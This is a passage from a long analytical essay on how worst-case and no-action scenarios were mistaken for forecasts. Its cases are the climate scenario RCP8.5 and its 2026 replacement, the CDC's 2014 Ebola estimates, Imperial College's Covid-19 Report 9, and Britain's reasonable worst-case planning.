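In RCP8.5, an economy of a given size in 2100 needs about 65% more energy than it would if energy use per unit of output kept falling at its historical rate. Fossil fuels supply most of that energy, and greenhouse gas emissions roughly triple from their 2000 level, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of CO2 a year.

Published accounts disagree about how much coal use grows in RCP8.5. Critics usually describe a fivefold increase by 2100 and Hausfather gives 6.5 times, but Riahi and colleagues wrote "almost 10 fold". Part of the gap may come from different starting years. World coal use grew by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011, so a tenfold increase on 2000 would be less than a sevenfold increase on 2010.

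### How the high case became the usual one

The paper labels the scenario prominently in its subtitle, "A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions". In their conclusion, however, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant it was at the high end of the many possible futures without climate policy. Dropping "high-emission" and changing "a" to "the" turns it into the one expected future. Elsewhere they called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". They seem to have meant that technical progress was slow, but an outsider could easily think "conservative" meant that the estimate was cautious and real emissions might well be higher. Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

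The other three scenarios all included some climate policy, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for a climate scientist who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without it. Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the new scenarios in 2010, had warned against this comparison because the four scenarios rested on different assumptions about society and technology. Energy modellers were supposed to supply matched scenarios in time for the IPCC's 2013 report, but published them only in 2017. By 2019 Glen Peters, of the Norwegian research centre CICERO, thought that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" understood why the two sets of scenarios existed.

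Climate scientists also had good reason to run RCP8.5, because strong warming is easier to study. Suppose a region's temperature naturally varies by about 0.5°C from decade to decade. Warming of 1°C is only twice that variation, while warming of 4°C is eight times that variation, so its effects on rainfall or storms are much easier to see. The scientists also wanted continuity with earlier reports, which had included similar high scenarios. Both reasons hold even if RCP8.5 is unlikely. But many researchers who study effects on people and nature used the same scenario, and their readers wanted to know what was going to happen.

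Some outsiders noticed this mislabelling early. Kummer (2015), writing on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, objected that scientists "often inaccurately describe RCP8.5 as the baseline scenario", although he considered it an essential worst case for planning.

The American government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, which 13 federal agencies produced in 2018, sensibly used RCP8.5 alongside milder scenarios. But it also claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5, which made the high case look like the path the world was on. Peters told Hausfather that this kind of comparison cannot identify the right scenario, because modellers start all the scenarios from the same base year, so they all look "on track" at first. The White House dismissed the assessment, partly for including RCP8.5. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible'*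 (2026) quotes the then press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, calling the scenario "the most extreme version" and "not based on facts". RCP8.5 was the most extreme of the four, as she said, but that was no reason to ignore what the agencies had found with the milder scenarios.

### Coal, carbon and the 2020 comment in Nature

In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017), the energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi disputed the assumption on which RCP8.5 most depends, a return to coal. They argued that energy modellers had expected this return since the 1970s because they based their outlooks on the total amount of coal in the ground, much of which may never be worth digging up. After allowing for this bias, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely" and advised against using it as a research priority or a policy benchmark.

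This is a strong argument against expecting RCP8.5, but a weaker one for calling it impossible, because the amount of coal worth mining depends on future prices and technology. Geologists distinguish *reserves*, which companies could extract at today's prices with today's methods, from the much larger *resources*, which include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits. The high-end scenario that replaced RCP8.5 in 2026 has lower emissions, but it still uses considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, though less than total resources.

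Expert estimates of the likelihood of RCP8.5 varied widely. Hausfather mentions a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. If the chance of a century without climate policy were, for example, 20%, the survey's 5% would imply a 1% overall chance of reaching RCP8.5 by that route (0.2 × 0.05).

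In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters took the argument to a much larger audience with a comment in the journal Nature. The headline called the "business as usual" story misleading, and they asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that RCP8.5 was becoming "increasingly implausible with every passing year" as clean energy became cheaper and coal use levelled off.

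The old description persisted in press coverage of the comment. Inside Climate News headlined its report *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*. Hausfather and Peters had argued that the worst case was less *likely* than people thought, not that it would be less dire. A world that followed RCP8.5 would be just as hot as before. Further down, the reporter explained that RCP8.5 was meant to give policymakers a glimpse of a "business as usual" world, which was the description the comment was written to correct.

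Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Michael Mann replied with a post titled *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020). Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was happy to drop the phrase, but in *BAU wow wow* (2020) he called the point "just not very substantive" because larger questions about the future remained.

Other defenders replied that RCP8.5 still matched cumulative emissions, the running total that largely determines warming. This was a fair description of the past, but it was poor evidence about 2100 because the total responds slowly to changes in annual emissions. Suppose the world emits a steady 40 billion tonnes a year for ten years, while a scenario starts at 40 billion and grows by 2% a year. By the tenth year, the scenario's annual emissions are 22% too high, but its total for the decade is only 12%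 too high. If the comparison also includes the earlier decades in which the two were identical, the gap almost disappears. Actual annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, as McSweeney and colleagues show.

The better defence is that feedbacks in the carbon cycle could produce a high forcing from lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumes. Warming can thaw frozen ground, for example, which releases more CO2 and methane. Modellers had mostly excluded this possibility by giving every climate model the same preset concentrations of greenhouse gases. When researchers gave the models RCP8.5's *emissions* instead, the average forcing in 2100 was 8.75 rather than 8.5 watts per square metre. An extra 0.25 watts is far too little to raise a middling scenario from 6 or 6.5 to 8.5, though larger feedbacks than those models contained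 could narrow the gap.

Schmidt offers a different reason in a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026). Researchers ran a set of ice-sheet models with a high and a low scenario, and even under RCP8.5 none of them melted Greenland's ice as fast as it was actually melting. If a model responds too weakly, an unrealistically high emissions scenario may give a more realistic result because the two errors offset each other. That can help a specialist who knows how far the model falls short, but a planner who reads only that the result is for "business as usual" can't know that the scenario is compensating for a weak model.

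### The scenarios that replaced it

By then RCP8.5 had a successor, SSP5-8.5, with the same forcing but based on a different society, a rich one with fast economic growth and a population that peaks around 2050. Modellers had trouble reaching such high emissions again, and managed it with only one of the five social storylines they tried.

On 7 April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the design of the next set of scenarios, which climate modellers will run for the IPCC's seventh assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They added that many of the old scenarios with the lowest emissions had also become unrealistic, because the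 world had failed to cut emissions quickly after 2020.

By "plausible" they mean that the likelihood is not negligible. They acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement, and they give no probabilities. Their new High scenario has emissions as high as they consider plausible, in a world where governments roll back climate policy and progress in clean technology slows. They stress that it is not a "business-as-usual" scenario. In the Medium scenario, the policies in force in 2025 continue, but they warn that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario".

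The April paper contained only placeholder emissions. From these, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, calculated warming in 2100 of 2.8°C for Medium, with a range of 2.1 to 3.7°C, and about 3.3°C for High, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C. The final emissions data came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), Hausfather ran them through the same simple climate model and got slightly higher results for Medium:

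| Scenario | Climate policy | CO2 in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Total CO2, 2024–2100, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | None | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Rolled back | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Frozen at 2025 level | 34 | 2,810 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Low | Strengthened quickly | −9 | 670 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | Strengthened as fast as plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

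Emissions are negative when people remove more CO2 from the air than they release. Researchers are now running the new scenarios in full-scale climate models, and the results may differ from these.

The top of the range has fallen a long way, but very high temperatures are still possible because warming continues after 2100 in both the High and Medium scenarios. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at about 60% in High and 25% in Medium. A study of what 4°C would do to crops or coastlines is therefore still useful, even if it used RCP8.5 to reach that temperature and its dates now look too early.

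### Did RCP8.5 become implausible, or was it always?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that RCP8.5 is implausible now, but they disagree about who deserves credit or blame. That depends on whether the scenario was a realistic danger in 2011. If it was, the world has escaped that danger; otherwise, scientists spent a decade frightening people with a future that was not going to happen.

Chris Smith, one of the new scenarios' designers, told the climate website Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010, and that the world had since curbed emissions enough to rule it out. The European Commission, in *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026), likewise credits "real progress in global climate action". But the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. told the New York Times, in *Why scientists retired the dire climate scenario used for over a decade* (2026), that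 researchers had known for a decade that the scenario was implausible. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against climate regulation, writes in *RCP8.5* (2026) that it was "never plausible as a reference case".

Much of the disagreement comes from using "implausible" and "unlikely" interchangeably. Detlef van Vuuren, who led both the original set of scenarios and the new one, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". That is consistent with the claim that it has only now become implausible, because an event's probability can fall from 5% to almost zero without the event ever having been likely. The scenario was easier to take seriously in 2011, when coal use had just grown by 50% in a decade. At that rate, it would have increased tenfold in under sixty years.

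Hausfather, Peters and Forster try to measure how much of the change is real. The gap between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario is about 1.7°C, but they argue that RCP8.5 is the wrong starting point. The no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database average about 3.5°C of warming by 2100:

3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

On this estimate, policy and technology account for about two-fifths of the apparent improvement. The remaining 1°C comes from using RCP8.5 as the baseline, when the world was probably never heading for it.

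The calculation has the same weakness as the original 90th percentile, since the average of a collection of scenarios is not a forecast. The three scientists acknowledge that nobody can know what path the world would have taken. But other estimates support their result. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected about 3.5°C of warming without further action, and the research project Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for existing policies has since fallen to 2.6°C. It seems fair to conclude that climate policy and cheaper clean energy have achieved a lot, and that people who measure this progress by subtracting today's expected warming from RCP8.5's make it look more than twice as large as it is.

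### From "highly unlikely" to "wrong"

The Trump administration had described the scenario accurately a year before it was retired. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", on how federal agencies should use research. In the passage that McSweeney and colleagues reproduce, officials called RCP8.5 "a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions", citing coal use that exceeds recoverable reserves as an example. They added that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had given that warning in Nature.

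The accusation attached to this description was less fair. Officials listed RCP8.5 among examples of the previous government using science in a "highly misleading manner", but the use they described was assessing the possible effects of a "higher" warming scenario. High-end scenarios are meant for that purpose, and the word "higher" told readers that this was one. An agency would have misled people if it had presented the result as the expected future, as the 2018 assessment came close to doing when it claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5.

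The administration's 2025 climate report included a stronger version of the complaint. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its authors acknowledged that RCP8.5's designers had meant it as a low-probability scenario, but argued that its widespread use as a no-policy baseline had created "a bias towards alarm" in climate impact research. Hausfather has called it "a reasonable criticism" that people too often took RCP8.5 for business as usual.

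On 16 May 2026, however, President Trump posted on Truth Social that the United Nations' top climate committee had now conceded that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The executive order had described RCP8.5 as a worst case, but the post treated it as a failed prediction. The committee was presumably the IPCC, which had made no such concession. The IPCC doesn't produce scenarios, and it replied that it did not own this one. Van Vuuren and colleagues had not called any projection wrong either. Events have not tested the RCP8.5 projections, because the world has not burned the coal that the scenario assumes. Scientists who claimed that the world was heading for RCP8.5, however, did make a bad forecast.

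Sympathetic newspapers and websites spread the president's version. McSweeney and colleagues found that The Australian told readers scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", and that the New York Post claimed the IPCC had quietly adjusted its scenarios. Science Feedback, in *What is RCP8.5*, found websites calling the scenario "junk science" and "climate change lies". More careful outlets also made mistakes. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, explained that RCP8.5 was never a forecast, but wrote of the IPCC's "likely elimination" of it, although the decision was not the IPCC's. The Philadelphia Inquirer made the same mistake, and in an article correcting the president it wrote that the IPCC's most optimistic scenario "forecast" warming of roughly 1.5°C.

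The Medium scenario could easily become the next "business as usual". Hausfather and Ritchie wrote in 2019 that a 3°C world was now business as usual, and van Vuuren told Carbon Brief in May 2026 that the world was "now on a trajectory to 2.5-3C of warming". Both are reasonable summaries of current policy, but a reader who compares them with Medium's 2.9°C will probably conclude that scientists predict 2.9°C. Hausfather wrote in September that there is no reason to expect governments to leave their policies unchanged for the rest of the century, though it "may be tempting" to treat Medium as a forecast.

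## Deaths if nothing is done: Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in March 2020

Governments usually change climate policy over years, so a scenario that assumes no policy changes can stay close to reality for a decade. In an epidemic, the same assumption can fail within weeks. Epidemiologists still calculate no-action scenarios because a minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know how many deaths the closure would prevent. That number is the difference between deaths with schools open and deaths with schools closed. If the schools close, nobody can observe how many people would have died with them open, so that figure has to come from a model.

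Fairly small changes in behaviour can make such a figure false. The *reproduction number* is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose 100 people have a disease with a reproduction number of 1.8, and compare the tenth round of infection with and without a halving of risky contacts:

Contacts unchanged: 100 × 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 35,700 new cases

Contacts halved: 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 new cases

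If fear of the deaths estimated for an epidemic with no response leads people to keep their distance or governments to send doctors, publishing that estimate has helped bring the death toll closer to the one estimated with a response.

### The CDC's Ebola spreadsheet

By the end of August 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa, most of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) modelled how the epidemic might develop, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Their Excel spreadsheet model divided patients into three groups: those in hospital, those at home or in a community setting with precautions that included safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. On average, each patient in the first two groups infected fewer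 than one other person, but only about 18% of patients in Liberia were in those groups.

The modellers adjusted the spreadsheet until it reproduced the cases reported so far, then let it run with nothing changed. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. On that course there would be 8,000 by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. Most of this is the arithmetic of doubling, since the 112 days between those dates have room for 5.6 doublings:

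8,000 × 2⁵·⁶ ≈ 390,000

The model's total is higher, probably because cases in Liberia, the worse-hit country at the time, were doubling every 15 to 20 days.

Meltzer and colleagues multiplied 550,000 by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million. They based this factor on a single day, 28 August, for which experts' estimate of the number of hospital beds in use was about 2.5 times the model's. They warned that under-reporting could vary by region and over time. By January the CDC had lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2 for Sierra Leone, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2015).

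The two totals therefore describe the same epidemic, first in reported cases and then in estimated actual cases. The CDC presented them in press text published by Infection Control Today as "a range of between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases", which makes 550,000 look like the total for a milder epidemic.

Meltzer and colleagues also ran the model with interventions and found that the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in one of the two safer groups by late December. They then varied the date when treatment began to expand. Reported cases peaked at 1,335 a day if the expansion began on 23 September and at 4,178 if it began a month later. With another month's delay, cases had reached 10,184 a day when the run ended on 20 January. Planners could use these comparisons directly and needed the no-action case only as a starting point.

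### "These are not projections"

The modellers stated the condition attached to the large figures every time they gave them. They wrote in their abstract that the higher projections would "become very unlikely" as promised aid arrived. On the day of publication Frieden (2014), in *CDC Statement from the Director*, pointed out that the estimates left out everything governments had done or planned since August. The agency's *Questions and Answers* (2014) described the estimates as "a warning and a call to action".

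At that day's press briefing, a CNN reporter asked Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, about the "projections". Frieden replied, "These are not projections" (CDC 2014). But he had used the word for them himself a few minutes earlier. Meltzer and colleagues used it too, and also wrote of "forecasts" and the "predicted number of future cases". The figures were projections by the usual definition, and Frieden presumably meant that they weren't forecasts. He said twice in the briefing that the worst figures would not come true.

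*Media Sources Continue To Report On CDC, WHO Estimates Of Ebola's Spread*, a list compiled by the American health policy organisation KFF, shows that newsrooms labelled the estimates differently. Politico called 1.4 million a "worst case scenario", The Hill wrote that cases "could hit" that number, and Reuters wrote that the United States "forecasts more than 500,000 Ebola cases". The New York Times' *Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million in 4 Months, C.D.C. Estimates* (2014) was given a new headline about the "best and worst outcomes" some five hours later. At the public broadcaster PBS, Kane (2014), in *CDC*, stated the condition in the opening sentence and asked in the headline how likely the figure was. A blogger noted the next morning, in *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), that the caveats generally came "much further down the page". Frieden had called the focus on the big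 number "unavoidable".

The label "worst case" doesn't quite fit, though it was the most common one and CDC staff later used it too. In the model, the virus kept spreading at its August rate, but it could have spread faster. A no-action scenario includes a pessimistic assumption about the response, but its other assumptions may be moderate.

The final count was far lower. CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) lists 10,678 cases in Liberia and 14,124 in Sierra Leone. That makes 24,802 over the whole epidemic, less than 5% of 550,000. Comparing this count with 1.4 million makes the gap look two and a half times wider than it was, because the larger figure includes unreported cases and the count doesn't.

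The scenario was soon judged as a failed forecast. Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* observed that the "doomsday prophecies" were not coming true and asked why the models were "so far off". The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* called the 1.4 million a "worst-case prediction". Martin Meltzer, the lead modeller, stated the scenario's assumption in an interview for Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, but wrongly used the word "forecasts": "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change."

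### The dispute in Nature

*Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) had raised the complaint in Nature in November 2014, when new cases in Liberia were levelling off. It said that models had "failed to accurately project the outbreak's course". Its examples did not include the CDC's model. The main example came from Alessandro Vespignani of Northeastern University, whose team predicted on 7 October that Liberia would have between 6,900 and 34,400 cases by 24 October. The WHO's count on 25 October was 6,535. Vespignani replied that the prediction was a worst-case scenario in which containment failed.

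Caitlin Rivers and a large group of fellow modellers argued in *Ebola* (Rivers, 2014) that Butler had misrepresented the purpose of models. They said the models had helped to inspire the international response, and that case counts falling below the modelled baseline were an early sign that the response was working. Medical Xpress made the same argument in its headline, *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014).

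The first part of the reply is fair, but the second holds only if the baseline was right. Cases below the baseline may mean that the response worked or that the baseline was too high, and the count alone doesn't show which. Butler also mentioned two models that had tried to include control measures and still didn't match the Liberian data. He had some excuse for treating the figures as forecasts, because Rivers's own earlier paper, *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola*, contained "model forecasts" to the end of December with "no sign of having reached a peak".

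Forecasting the epidemic was possible over short periods. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) correctly forecast the slowdown in Liberia and the continued growth in Sierra Leone through November. It also found that very different future paths fitted the early data about equally well, which is a good reason to distrust any single curve that runs for months.

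### Who acted in Liberia

The usual defence of a no-action figure is that it didn't come true because people acted. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, tested this for Liberia. The September model had implied about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October, and the country reported 6,525. They estimated that isolating patients in treatment units or safer community settings from 23 September onwards had prevented 9,097 cases, a little over half of the gap. Earlier changes in behaviour may account for some of the rest, or the September baseline may have been too high. The test isn't independent, because it used the same CDC model that produced the September figure.

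The timing is also a difficulty, because in Lofa County, one of the first places in Liberia that Ebola reached, cases peaked in the week of 18–24 August, a month before the CDC published its estimates. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, found that the local treatment centre had grown from 10 beds in June to about 100 by mid-August, and that the share of patients who sought care roughly doubled over the outbreak.

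The American treatment units came too late to explain the decline in cases. Nine of the eleven never received a patient, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* (2015). According to a New York Times report excerpted in KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*, many officials gave more credit to the "inexpensive, nimble measures taken by residents". In the capital, Monrovia, health workers isolated large numbers of patients in late September and removed bodies promptly, and cases then fell. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* lists six reasons for the country's success, including government leadership, foreign help and community efforts, and finds that no single factor explains it.

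So people did act, but many of them were Liberians who had seen the disease for themselves and did not need the CDC's spreadsheet model to prompt them. Ebola was also fairly easy to slow. *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* gives estimates of its reproduction number, *R*, between 1.2 and 2.2. To stop an outbreak, people must prevent a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of transmissions, or 17% at the low end and 55% at the high end.

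The model's effect on foreign governments is harder to judge. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that American officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of these estimates, and that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. President Obama had announced the military mission a week before the estimates came out, so their publication didn't prompt it, though officials may well have seen them earlier.

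### Imperial College's Report 9

One of the scientists whom Butler interviewed in 2014 was Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who said that modellers should "do our best to communicate the many uncertainties". On 16 March 2020 Ferguson's team published the best-known no-action figures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, simulated individual people mixing in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed a reproduction number of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% of those infected. With no change in behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus. For the roughly 65 million people of Great Britain, a back-of-envelope version gives:

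65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

The full simulation gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Neither figure includes extra deaths from hospitals being full, although demand for intensive care beds would have peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

The rest of the report is about what governments could do. *Mitigation* meant slowing the epidemic while protecting the people most at risk. *Suppression* meant pushing the reproduction number below 1 and switching restrictions on and off to keep it there until a vaccine arrived. These are the results for Great Britain at a reproduction number of 2.4. The ranges depend on how many intensive care cases trigger the restrictions.

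| Strategy | Deaths | Share of the time with general social distancing |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | None |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | None |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 68–87% |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 81–89% |
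| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 71–78% |

The suppression figures cover two years. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", chiefly because mitigation would still have required eight times the available intensive care beds. They had reached this conclusion only in the few days before publication, after new data from Italy and Britain. The Oman Observer's *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* credits the study with changing British policy.

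### From "would predict" to "predicted"

Ferguson and colleagues clearly labelled the no-action case in one place, where they wrote of the "(unlikely) absence" of control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour. They then wrote, in a widely quoted sentence, that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths". Only "would" marks the figure as hypothetical in that last clause. They also normally use "predict" for anything the model produces, from infections to hospital beds, so they share the blame for the figure being quoted as a prediction.

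Summaries of the report soon dropped the word "would". *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, kept the condition that the epidemic was unmitigated but changed the verb to "they predict". According to a text reposted in *COVID-19 Milestone Series*, the report "predicted" the deaths "without some kind of coordinated pandemic response" and set an upper boundary for worst-case scenarios. That text is wrong about the condition, which also ruled out uncoordinated responses, such as a pensioner deciding to stay at home. It is also wrong about the upper boundary, because the same report gives 550,000 British deaths at a reproduction number of 2.6.

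Other writers presented the projection better. An American news report quoted by the economics site Econlib said the figure of 2.2 million deaths depended on what individuals did as well as the government. Imperial College London's press office began *COVID-19* with the likely effect of the public health measures.

Thomas House, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that modellers' outputs were not really predictions, but "every single one is described as a prediction in the media". Critics then called the models terrible, he said, because the predicted events hadn't happened. His comments appeared in Full Fact's article *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021). British modellers faced the same complaint about their scenarios for the autumn of 2020.

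Some defenders also treated the figures as forecasts. The Econlib writer called Ferguson's estimates "basically correct" two years later, when the official American death toll had passed 900,000. That toll is nearer to the report's mitigation result for the United States, 1.1 to 1.2 million, than to 2.2 million. The deaths also occurred under a mix of restrictions, voluntary caution and vaccines that resembled none of the scenarios, so the toll does little to confirm any of them.

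### What could show a no-action figure to be wrong

As with any projection, nobody can check a no-action figure against what happened if its condition wasn't met. Either 5,000 or 300,000 deaths in Great Britain after its lockdown would have been consistent with the claim that 510,000 people would have died if nothing had changed.

Critics can still test a model against cases reported before the response takes effect. The CDC model's estimates were within 9% of reported cases in each country, but for a date less than three weeks after its last data. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that about three months might be a more suitable limit for projections, and their figure of 550,000 cases was for almost five months ahead.

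The inputs are also open to challenge. Ferguson and colleagues gave their 0.9% death rate a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the British toll runs from about 230,000 to about 790,000. That range was missing wherever "510,000" appeared alone. The University of Washington's *Effects of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Cases, Deaths, and Demand* summarises a separate model by Davies and colleagues, which put the United Kingdom's toll without mitigation at 350,000. Later death counts cannot settle which team was closer, but better estimates of the death rate can help.

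A third check uses the scenario closest to what people did, as Howerton and colleagues did with American Covid projections. The CDC wrote in September 2014 that ending the Ebola epidemic would require about 70% of patients to be in safer settings. Washington and Meltzer later estimated that 55% of patients in Liberia were in such settings in the period up to the end of October, when cases were already falling. The model may therefore have underestimated how much isolation would help, as well as overestimated how bad the epidemic would be without it.

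### People who change their behaviour without orders

Critics can also object that the no-action scenario was never likely, because frightened people avoid crowds even without government orders. Ferguson and colleagues agreed, calling significant spontaneous changes in behaviour "highly likely" in their introduction. Sweden's experience supports this. It had no British-style lockdown, but its Covid deaths peaked on 8 April 2020, the same day as in England and Wales. Deaths then fell much faster in England and Wales, so the lockdown probably still made a difference.

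The objection matters most when people use the no-action figure to measure what a policy achieved. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody changed anything, 300,000 if people took their own precautions, and 100,000 under a lockdown. The lockdown saves 200,000 lives. A minister who subtracts from the no-action figure would claim 400,000, crediting the lockdown with the 200,000 lives that people's own precautions would have saved anyway.

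Report 9 has no scenario in which people protect themselves and the government does nothing. Modellers can answer that they had no sound way to calculate the deaths in that case. Graham Medley, who headed the British government's group of pandemic modellers, told Full Fact that weather is easier to forecast than disease because the amount of rain doesn't depend on how many people take umbrellas. Voluntary caution also depends partly on the warnings people hear, which in March 2020 included the figure of 510,000. But Ferguson and colleagues had guessed how many households would obey a quarantine, and could have made a similar guess about how cautious people would be without orders.

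## Britain's reasonable worst case and the 4,000 deaths a day

Report 9 showed British ministers what an uncontrolled epidemic might do. Seven months later, when ministers announced a second lockdown for England, their advisers showed the public a graph with a curve that passed 4,000 deaths a day. That curve was a draft for a *reasonable worst case*, the severe but plausible scenario that British officials use for planning.

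### How officials choose a reasonable worst case

Each risk on the government's list belongs to a department, which has to describe one bad version of it. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk", with enough detail for officials to compare, say, a flood with a power cut. They estimate how likely the scenario is only after it has been described.

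The definition excludes "highly unlikely" versions of a risk but sets no probability for the one officials choose. In the 2026 register, the UK government sorts scenarios into likelihood bands from below 0.2% to above 25%. The name of an insurer's once-in-200-years loss includes its probability, but a reader who knows only that a figure is a reasonable worst case can't tell whether to expect it once in a decade or once in a thousand years.

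The statistician Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, explains what the single scenario is good for. If small events do little damage and two big ones in a year are very unlikely, then:

Expected loss per year ≈ chance of at least one event that bad × average loss if one happens

Planners can usually estimate the loss fairly well, because they can describe the event in detail or take one from history, such as the solar storm of 1859. Rougier considers the chance of the event much harder to estimate.

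The two halves of the formula also have to refer to the same event. In a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, an official put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century, so it was the chance of *any* pandemic, however mild. Multiplying the two numbers gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is too high unless every pandemic is as bad as the worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes the briefing. It also notes that Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, was uneasy that people could take reasonable worst-case scenarios for predictions.

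### A worst case that was too mild

By the autumn of 2020 the government had a reasonable worst-case scenario of 85,000 deaths for the coming winter. Slides released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that the scenario assumed infections would double once in August and again in early September, "decisive action" would then hold them level until early November, and further measures would fail after that.

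The decisive action did not come in time. In the scenario, England had 12,000 to 13,000 new infections a day throughout October. By the middle of the month, government modellers estimated the true number at 43,000 to 74,000, according to City AM's *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns*. That is at least three times the worst case. The newspaper called the scenario's 85,000 deaths "previously forecast", although SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2020) had said that the scenario should not be interpreted as a forecast.

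The Conservative MP Aaron Bell later said that he could not reconcile a flat October with either "reasonable" or "worst case". He had a point, because the planners had assumed a successful government response, which made the scenario optimistic about the autumn and pessimistic only about the winter. They needed a new scenario, and in early October several university teams began trying out versions of it.

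### The slide of 31 October 2020

At a press conference on Saturday 31 October, the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, presented some of that early work. He and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, spoke before the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) includes a graph titled "Winter scenarios from early working analysis", which shows daily deaths in England "if no changes in policy or behaviour". A line in capitals describes the curves as scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts", and the source line dates them to the week of 9 October.

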